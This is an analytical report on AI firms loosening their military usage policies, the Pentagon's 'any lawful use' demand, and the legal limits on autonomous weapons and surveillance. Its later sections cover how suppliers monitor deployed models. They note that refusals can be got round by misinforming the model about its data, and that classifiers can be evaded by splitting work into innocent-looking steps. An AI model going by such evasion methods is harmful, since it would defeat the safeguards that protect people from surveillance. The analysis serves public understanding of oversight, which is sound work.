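Google's rule was older and grew out of a defense contract to help the US military analyze drone footage under a program called Project Maven. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and dozens resigned (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). That June, Google published a set of principles that listed applications it would not pursue.

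Google's *AI Principles* listed four kinds of technology that the company would not design or deploy: weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people; technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms"; technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights; and technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google said the list might evolve.

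The list was still online on 30 January 2025 (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). Google removed it on 4 February. In its announcement, *Responsible AI*, Google promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". Google therefore kept two of the four old items in a softer form and dropped its separate promises on weapons and surveillance.

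The old promise on weapons worked like a red line because it applied regardless of the expected benefit. Under the new principles, Google could build a weapon if it judged the benefits large enough and the weapon lawful. Google explained the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership, and said that democracies should lead and companies should help governments with national security. The announcement did not mention weapons or surveillance. A year later, Google (2026) said the new principles reflected its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks, which is too general to explain why it dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance.

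### The Pentagon agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI had received a contract of the same value the month before. The companies were to develop AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as generating text, for a "variety of mission areas" that the office did not define. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026).

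Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) noted that $200 million was a ceiling and that the Pentagon might not exercise all its options. The sums were also small for these companies. OpenAI had reported annualized revenue of $10 billion in June and raised $40 billion in March, so even the full $200 million would have been about 2% of a year's revenue.

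The agreements could still be worth more than their face value, because a company that does well on a first project is well placed to bid for the next, and the Pentagon's annual budget is roughly a trillion dollars. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI also announced its products would be available to every federal office and agency through the government's central purchasing list. Its award was therefore part of a larger push into government sales.

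### What Anthropic's Pentagon policy allowed

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best public account of the rules for this work. The order comes from one of the lawsuits Anthropic brought after its negotiations with the Pentagon failed. The court relied largely on declarations from Anthropic's side, but the government did not dispute these facts.

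By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, certain kinds of intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The 2024 exceptions had covered only the analysis of intelligence. The court did not give a date for each permission, so the one for offensive cyber operations could have come before or after the $200 million agreement.

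Readers of Anthropic's help page would have had little idea of this. In March 2026 the company still said there that it allowed some agencies to analyze foreign intelligence and that its other restrictions remained, including the one on malicious cyber operations. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a lawful military operation is not "malicious" and that it gave foreign intelligence analysis only as an example of a possible exception. But outsiders learned what the Pentagon could do with Claude because of a lawsuit, and most government contracts never go to court.

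In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Until then, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov under the restrictions without objecting. They included bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

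Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to give up the limits on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The court's account of the facts does not list the restrictions Anthropic agreed to drop, so it is unclear whether they included the ban on designing weapons. The negotiations collapsed before the parties signed anything, so Anthropic's concessions may never have taken effect. The Pentagon's response included designating the company a supply chain risk.

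Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. A better model could eventually overcome that objection. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, which would remain true however good the model became. The limit on autonomous warfare is therefore less absolute than it sounds, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for "bright red lines" on both subjects in an essay that January.

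Anthropic may have been willing to make exceptions even to these two limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, declared in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders had discussed exceptions at a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to request one. Anthropic denies ever seeking an approval role in military decisions. It is unclear what its leaders offered, but a limit that a supplier can waive by phone is weaker than the prohibition the Global Call seeks.

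Anthropic's surveillance limit also protected Americans but not people outside the United States, and the same policy allowed some intelligence collection. The Global Call's example covers mass surveillance of anyone.

### Did defense contracts cause the changes?

If defense contracts led companies to change their rules, the contracts, or at least serious talks about them, should have come before the changes. The table lists each change with the known defense business from the same period.

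| Date | Change | Defense business around that time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes "military and warfare" from its bans | Already working with DARPA; $200 million agreement 17 months later |
| 2024 | Anthropic allows selected agencies to analyze foreign intelligence | Agencies begin using Claude that year; $200 million agreement in July 2025 |
| November 2024 | Meta opens Llama to defense agencies and contractors | Contractors already adapting Llama; Meta not among the four companies with 2025 agreements |
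| February 2025 | Google removes its weapons and surveillance promises | $200 million agreement five months later |
| Autumn 2025 to early 2026 | Anthropic agrees to drop most remaining restrictions | Agreement already signed; talks on a new deployment under way |

The large agreements of 2025 came too late to have directly caused the first four changes, but the dates are consistent with companies preparing to bid. OpenAI came close to admitting this when it said it wanted to be able to discuss national security work. Anthropic announced its exceptions as a way to serve government customers. By their own account, both companies changed their rules to permit government work, but their statements can't establish whether they mainly wanted money, influence or a safer country.

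Reporters have mostly inferred the commercial motive. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, observed that OpenAI's narrower ban could let it into the lucrative market for defense technology. That describes an effect of the change, not the reason for it. The Information reported that Meta, after opening Llama to defense users, advertised for a director to promote the use of its AI by federal, state and local governments. This suggests that Meta wanted government business, though it would also have needed a director for this work if it had opened Llama purely out of patriotism.

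Competition with China explains Meta's rule change better than Google's. If Meta feared that Chinese open models would become the world's standard, it had an obvious reason to put Llama in as many American institutions as possible. Google wrote more vaguely of global competition and democratic leadership. Those concerns might justify defense work in general, but they are a strange reason to drop a promise against surveillance that violates international norms. OpenAI did not mention China in the explanations that The Intercept quoted.

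Views of defense work may also have changed. Fortune wrote in July 2025 that Silicon Valley's taboo on working with the Defense Department had fallen away. This partly restates what the companies were doing, but it also helps explain how they could do it. Google's employees had made defense work difficult for the company in 2018 by objecting to it, and a company with fewer objectors can take a contract it would once have had to refuse. The fading taboo and a commercial motive could easily have both played a part.

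Anthropic's leaders gave a more positive reason. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He added that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic has sought national security customers since 2024, which is consistent with this belief, so it would be unfair to dismiss it as public relations. Still, he had good reason to stress his patriotism that day, because the Pentagon's deadline was the next afternoon.

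The Trump administration cannot explain most of the early changes, because only Google's came after Trump took office. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their rules while Joe Biden was president, and Meta announced its change the day before the 2024 election. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google's change came weeks after Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, attended the inauguration. The timing is suggestive, but no public statement or document connects the two events.

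The new administration had much more influence on what happened next. Its officials demanded permission for all lawful uses in the autumn of 2025, and in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause granting it. This episode is also the best evidence for the claim that companies loosen their rules because of contracts, since a customer with a signed agreement demanded looser rules for a new deployment and the supplier agreed to most of its demands.

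Anthropic still resisted some government demands. In 2025 federal law enforcement agencies were already complaining that its usage policy kept them from using Claude for surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. Anthropic kept the policy even though it annoyed the administration. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's final terms, putting the relationship at risk. Money and political pressure had some influence on Anthropic's rules, but not enough to remove the last two limits.

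Rivalry between the companies probably made every restriction harder to keep, because when one company relaxes its rules, the others lose more business by keeping theirs. For the changes of 2024 and early 2025, the only evidence of this is that they came close together. For the later negotiations, the US District Court gave an account of what was said. It reported that at a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other vendors to choose from, none of whom had raised such concerns. The Department of War was already advertising that GenAI.mil offered Google's Gemini.

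### The pledge to pause

On the day of that meeting, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its best-known safety promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. The new version replaced this with more flexible measures, including the narrower promises, described earlier, to delay a model.

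The coincidence led some news outlets to report the two stories together. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* linked them in its headline, though the article gave competition in the AI market as the company's reason. Duffy and Eadicicco of CNN noted that both events fell in the same week but wrote that the policy change was "separate and unrelated" to the Pentagon talks. They attributed this to an unnamed source, so the denial deserves only modest weight.

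There are better reasons to doubt the link. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude, while the pledge to pause was about whether Anthropic would keep building and releasing models. The court's account of the meeting mentions surveillance, autonomous weapons and the demand for all lawful uses, but not the pledge, though the Pentagon would arguably prefer a supplier that had not promised to stop. Two days after the meeting, Anthropic publicly refused the demand, which would have been odd if it had just given up its main safety promise to please the Pentagon.

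Anthropic cited competition as its reason. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor added that the chief executive of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns. Anthropic also describes this collective action problem in the policy itself. Hegseth's remark about other vendors put similar pressure on Anthropic's usage policy.

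## What "any lawful use" permits in US law

The clause that Anthropic refused replaces a supplier's list of forbidden uses with the single condition that the use be lawful. Hegseth made it a standard term in an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to add the clause to the department's AI contracts. The order exempts no supplier, so it covers OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic.

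Hegseth mainly wanted speed. He told commanders that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning risks from AI systems that don't quite do what people intend. He wanted new models in military use within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven flagship projects is to build AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). A supplier that wanted to discuss each sensitive use would slow all this down. There is also a respectable democratic argument for the clause, which is that elected officials and courts, rather than a company's lawyers, should decide what an army may do.

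The customer writes part of the law that determines what "any lawful use" permits. The executive branch can't change statutes or the Constitution on its own, but many of the detailed rules on weapons and intelligence are in presidential orders and Pentagon directives, which it can rewrite without asking Congress or the supplier. A company that agrees to "any lawful use" therefore agrees in advance to whatever those rules become. Even the current rules may not limit use under the contract, because a use that breaks an internal policy is not necessarily unlawful.

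### What the rule on autonomous weapons requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Its current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The rest of the directive is mostly about testing and approval. The military must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The people who use it must still follow the law of war.

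Most autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews. Before formal development starts, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before troops receive it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must all approve it. A weapon that has passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or intended targets change substantially. This requirement could matter a lot for AI models, which suppliers replace every few months.

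The directive does not require the senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, or for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or drones by shooting at incoming objects rather than people. It does not cover cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons.

That last exclusion fits general-purpose AI poorly. A model that sorts drone footage and recommends targets to a gunner is arguably not a weapon, although it may have more influence over who dies than the gun's software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

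When the department released the 2023 version of the directive, it said the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The word "appropriate" also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A commander might send out drones to attack any armored vehicle they find in a certain valley over the next hour. The commander has exercised judgment about the place, the time and the type of target, but no person approves the individual strikes. Reviewers could well find this use of drones appropriate, especially if the valley contained no civilians. Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare would presumably rule it out.

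Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons. That criticism is fair if the aim is a prohibition. The directive is a fairly demanding procedure for keeping badly tested weapons away from troops, provided that officials follow it. Outsiders can't easily check whether they do, because the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon when reporters asked, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

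### Who can change the rule

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the current version, and neither version needed a vote in Congress. As of March 2026, the department had last updated the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress.

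President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth until 3 September to issue it and requires the department to review the directive every year after that. It also rescinded President Biden's memorandum on the subject and the associated guidance. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the department to use it to tighten its definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

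Trump's instructions do not make clear whether the new version should be stricter or looser. He wanted "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, which sounds cautious, but he also wanted consistency with a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to a debate in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for dropping bombs with AI.

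Hegseth may also have a way around the existing text. His January memorandum set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can "waive non-statutory requirements". A departmental directive is a non-statutory requirement, so on a plain reading the board could waive the senior review. The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, and Hegseth may have been thinking of slow software approvals and hiring rules. But he listed testing and certification among the things that hold up new systems, and those are close to what the directive is for.

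Officials can also weaken a rule without amending or waiving it, by giving reviewers less time. In September 2026 Hegseth told the department to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The department said the order did not change the rules on operational use, and ten days may be plenty for a simple jammer. But in practice "lawful" often means that a department lawyer, working to a deadline Hegseth sets, has approved something.

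The six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2021 are less binding still. They encourage oversight, verification and monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said the requirements did not align with the tenets. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Most teams had taken at least first steps, and some projects were at an early stage. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo, "not a department instruction", so a team that ignored them would not obviously have done anything unlawful.

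In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. The public knows its contents only from Bloomberg's reporting, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous ones. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

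### How an agency can buy its way around a warrant

Suppose a defense intelligence agency wants to know who has been attending protests outside military bases. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. So the agency instead buys a file of location records covering the whole country from a data broker. Brokers buy these records from weather apps and games that collect their users' locations.

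The file identifies each phone by a number and leaves out the owner's name. This gives people little protection, because a phone that is at the same address every night probably belongs to someone who lives there. An AI system can work that out for every phone. It can then add property records, purchases and social media posts, pick out the phones that were near the protests, and write a short profile of each owner. Analysts could always have done this for a handful of suspects, but AI makes it practical to do for everyone in the file.

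The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argue in a brief supporting one of Anthropic's lawsuits (*Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae*, 2026) that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. The Constitution might still forbid these purchases, but in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose much of their constitutional protection for information they give to a bank or phone company. *Carpenter* narrowed that principle without abolishing it, and the groups say that intelligence agencies take a narrow view of the protection that remains. An agency can argue that *Carpenter* was about forcing a company to give up its records, whereas a broker sells them willingly.

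Government agencies have made such purchases for years. The groups cite reports that the US military bought location data from ordinary apps and that intelligence analysts used Americans' smartphone locations without warrants. They also cite a 2025 report that Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to buy a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones every day. The AI part of the example is plausible too. The groups also cite a report that the State Department would use AI to find foreign students who appeared "pro-Hamas" and revoke their visas.

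Some internal rules do apply. The Pentagon has a manual governing its intelligence units, and the intelligence agencies adopted a policy framework for commercial data in 2024. These rules may well stop an analyst from looking up a former girlfriend, but the executive branch wrote them and can revise them, just as it can revise the directive on weapons.

The groups also argue that people have few ways to enforce existing protections. People rarely know that an agency is watching them, so few can bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), which the ACLU helped litigate, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications. When courts do rule, they may take a long time. The National Security Agency had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk for years when an appeals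 court held in 2015 that the statute it relied on did not authorize the collection. Until that ruling, an "any lawful use" clause could have let the agency use a supplier's model on those records, and the supplier would have had trouble objecting.

Apart from the gap in the law, Anthropic worried that Claude might be unreliable even when used by an analyst who meant to obey the law. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company believed that using Claude for domestic surveillance could result in "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

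### The government's answer

The government argues that the law already protects Americans and that vendors should not add their own restrictions. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, he accused the company of trying to force the Pentagon to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Three days earlier, Hegseth had told the company that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department.

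NSPM-11 turned the first part of this answer into policy. It forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", requires respect for civil liberties and the laws on Americans' privacy, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for both. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, dismissed the language on rights as "lip service".

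That criticism is a little harsh, since a president's order to obey privacy law at least makes disobedience riskier for officials. But the order would not prevent the surveillance in the protest example, which is neither unlawful nor unauthorized if the purchase is legal and the agency's leaders have authorized it. The groups object that such purchases are legal, so a promise to follow the law does not address their complaint. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

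On weapons, the government goes further and denies that the disputed use is happening. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This may well be accurate about current practice, but as a description of future practice it is difficult to reconcile with the doctrine approved that April. A statement to a reporter is also not legally binding.

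The Pentagon has a reasonable argument, in principle, for refusing to sign a ban on things it does not intend to do. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" have unclear boundaries, and a commander facing incoming missiles does not want to wonder whether a supplier would call the defensive system autonomous. Just Security similarly notes that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Careful drafting could resolve much of this ambiguity, for example by exempting the defensive systems that Directive 3000.09 already treats separately, but it could not satisfy an official who objects to any veto by a supplier.

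### What contract wording can add

The useful test of any limit in an AI contract is whether the customer could remove it by changing its own rules. The table applies this test to wording used by the Pentagon, the White House and Anthropic.

| Wording | How the public knows it | Who can change the limit | Does it add to existing law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Published memorandum | Congress and the courts; for internal rules, the president and the Pentagon | No |
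| No "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" | Published presidential memorandum | The president | Hardly |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Published directive | The Pentagon | Adds testing and review, but bans no weapon |
| No mass surveillance of Americans | Court's account of Anthropic's policy | Anthropic and the Pentagon, by agreement | Yes, where it covers data that agencies can legally buy |
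| No lethal autonomous warfare | Court's account of Anthropic's policy | Anthropic and the Pentagon, by agreement | Yes |

The same test works for agreements with OpenAI, Google or xAI, and small differences in drafting matter a great deal. For example, a hypothetical clause could forbid a model to direct autonomous weapons "where law or department policy requires human control". This would forbid rather little, despite sounding like Anthropic's limit, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike. It would forbid even less if the Pentagon loosened the directive.

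A supplier could improve on this by naming the version of 25 January 2023 in the contract. The Pentagon would then have to follow that version when it used the supplier's model, even after a later amendment. This is worth having, although the 2023 version also permits autonomous weapons that pass review.

Surveillance clauses work similarly. A promise to follow the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, restates a duty the government already has. A ban on "intentional" surveillance of Americans adds something, but may not cover data about them that an agency collects while looking for someone else. A ban on using the model to track Americans through commercially purchased data would go well beyond existing law, because it would forbid the step that makes the protest example legal. It would also conflict with Hegseth's order that the department use models free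 from limits on lawful military applications, so the Pentagon would have to read the order loosely or make an exception. (How a supplier would notice a breach is a separate problem, which depends on its technical controls after delivery.)

### Limits that Congress could write

A statute would solve several of these problems. It would apply to models from any company and to systems the government built itself. The Pentagon could not waive it through the Barrier Removal Board, and a president could not repeal it by memorandum. For instance, Congress could require agencies to get a warrant before buying location data, or it could make the senior review of autonomous weapons a legal duty.

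The annual defense authorization bill is an obvious place for such limits. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's version for fiscal 2027, Section 917 would authorize a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would organize the use of autonomous weapons and might improve their testing, but creating it would not limit what the weapons may do. As of October 2026, the provision was only in the Senate version, and it was uncertain whether the final bill would include it.

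The Pentagon has a similar plan. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and the officials in charge want it operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that these officials planned to confer with Congress by the end of December about the powers the command would need. If Congress did not pass the legislation, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

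## What a supplier can see and stop after delivery

A supplier that wins a strong contract clause still has to find out when the customer breaks it. This is fairly easy for an ordinary web service, because every request passes through the supplier's computers. On a classified network, the supplier may see nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI made very different arrangements with the Pentagon, and neither arrangement gives the supplier a reliable way to enforce a limit that the Pentagon does not want.

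### Following Claude onto a classified network

In an August 2026 order, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described what happens when Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon. Anthropic's role in the deployment ends when it gives a new version of Claude Gov to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the model's security, give it prompts that resemble real work, compare its answers with human answers, and set baselines. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, although it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The Pentagon decides when the new model goes into use.

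If an analyst asks Claude Gov to go through intercepted messages, Anthropic cannot see the request. On the commercial version of Claude, the company's safeguards can spot harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block a request or change the model's behavior. The government may therefore have a useful record of its most worrying requests, some of which may have broken Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic cannot read the scores.

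Anthropic also has no way to switch the model off. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It can only train a replacement, which then goes through the same tests. Lin described the usage policy for the Pentagon's work as "a purely contractual limit". An agency that used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans would breach that limit, but the model would keep working and Anthropic would probably never know.

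Most of these facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an obvious interest in showing that his company could not sabotage the military. But the government backed away from its contrary account. On 17 March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

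What Anthropic does learn about military use may come mostly from conversations. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive once questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. (Microsoft was in a similar position with Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, until journalists reported how the unit was using its cloud.)

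Anthropic's remaining option is to withhold the next model, which would take effect slowly. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reported in early March that the military was using Claude extensively in the Iran war, through the contractor Palantir's Maven system. Days earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Anthropic had offered to help with a transition, but it had no technical means to cut off the military that week, even if it had wanted to. Refusing to replace the model would matter eventually, as it fell behind its rivals, but probably not during the operation that caused the dispute.

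### OpenAI keeps the model in the cloud

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It argued that other companies had removed technical safeguards and were relying mainly on usage policies. Lin's findings about Claude Gov suggest that this argument was largely fair.

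OpenAI relies on three controls. First, the Pentagon uses the models only through the cloud, so it has no copy to install on a drone or other "edge device". Second, OpenAI runs a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, which it can update during the contract. Third, OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI doesn't explain whether these engineers and researchers read prompts or can stop a task under way. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms.

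The cloud restriction is an obstacle to weapons that must choose targets without a connection. A drone whose radio link has been jammed, for example, needs a model on board because it cannot reach one in a data center. But OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment" is too strong. A model in a data center could search surveillance footage, choose a building and send its coordinates to a missile battery, with no person checking the choice. The missile would not need a model on board to fly to those coordinates.

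OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon does little to close this gap. It says the Pentagon will not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also says later changes in law or policy cannot loosen these standards, because the contract refers to them as they exist today. But those standards include the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each strike.

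The surveillance terms are better, at least since OpenAI and the Pentagon revised them on 2 March. They now prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data the government bought. This covers the earlier example, in which buying location records made it legal to surveil protesters. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

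The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that lawyers and employees remained skeptical because the government could still surveil Americans "incidentally". Any ban limited to deliberate surveillance has this weakness.

### Amodei's case against the safety layer

Amodei attacked these controls in a memo to more than 2,000 employees, which The Information published on 4 March. He estimated that approaches like OpenAI's safety layer were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. The percentages are a guess, but he also gave a technical argument worth taking seriously.

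Amodei argues that a model lacks the facts that decide whether a use is acceptable. When a model labels a vehicle as hostile, it has no information about whether an officer will review the label or a weapon will automatically fire on the vehicle. When it sorts a table of phone records, the table may not show whether the records belong to Americans or foreigners, or whether a broker sold them without their owners' consent. Amodei also wrote that getting around a model's refusals is often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing".

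A classifier that reads the same prompts has the same problem. It could catch careless violations, such as an analyst openly asking for a list of everyone at a protest. It would have far more trouble detecting the same work if an agency divided it into innocent-looking steps, such as cleaning a file, matching phone numbers to addresses and summarizing the results.

Cleared staff could do better than a filter because they can ask what a task is for. An engineer who works with an intelligence team for months may learn where its data comes from, which no filter could work out from a prompt. Their usefulness depends on where OpenAI's staff work, what they can see and whether they can report a concern to the company without breaking secrecy law. OpenAI did not answer these questions when it announced the agreement. Connie LaRossa, who leads its US national security policy, said on 4 March that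 the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The two sides had given themselves three months to settle details, including the technical mechanisms.

Amodei was hardly a neutral critic. He wrote the memo within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to OpenAI and later apologized for it (Fortune, 2026). His argument also shows the weakness of Anthropic's own position. Palantir had offered Anthropic a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses, but Amodei dismissed it as a way to placate unhappy employees. That left Anthropic relying on strict wording it could not enforce. Adding a safety layer that was 20% real to the same wording would have been an improvement.

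Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He called this "very suspicious" because it was the use that worried Anthropic most. A few days later, the Pentagon accepted different language on purchased data from OpenAI. The public backlash may have changed its mind, or it may have found a ban on "deliberate" tracking more acceptable than a ban on analyzing data in bulk.

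### What outsiders can verify

OpenAI promises that its setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, by which it means independently of the Pentagon. It names no outside body that checks the classifiers or counts how often they block something, and it has published only excerpts of the contract. The public therefore has to trust OpenAI to report on its own customer, and secrecy law may prevent it from reporting much.

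| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's role after delivery | Responds to feedback and requests | Runs the safety layer |
| Supplier can see prompts | No | Its classifiers presumably can; unclear whether staff can |
| Supplier can block a request | Only through training done before delivery | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Supplier can change safeguards | Only by supplying a new model that the Pentagon accepts | Yes, by updating classifiers |
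| Source of the public account | Court findings that the government did not dispute | OpenAI's own statement |

The evidence that Anthropic lacks control is better than the evidence that OpenAI has it. Anthropic had to describe its arrangement in court, against an opponent that had lawyers and its own access to the systems. OpenAI's arrangement may work as the company describes, but nobody has tested its claims in the same way.

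### Refusals travel with the model

After delivery, Anthropic keeps one technical influence over Claude, even on a network it cannot reach, which is the model's trained tendency to refuse some requests. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), a federal appeals court's ruling in the second of Anthropic's lawsuits, describes the training. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of general principles. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said these include "respecting values such as individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained this way might well refuse to compile profiles of protesters.

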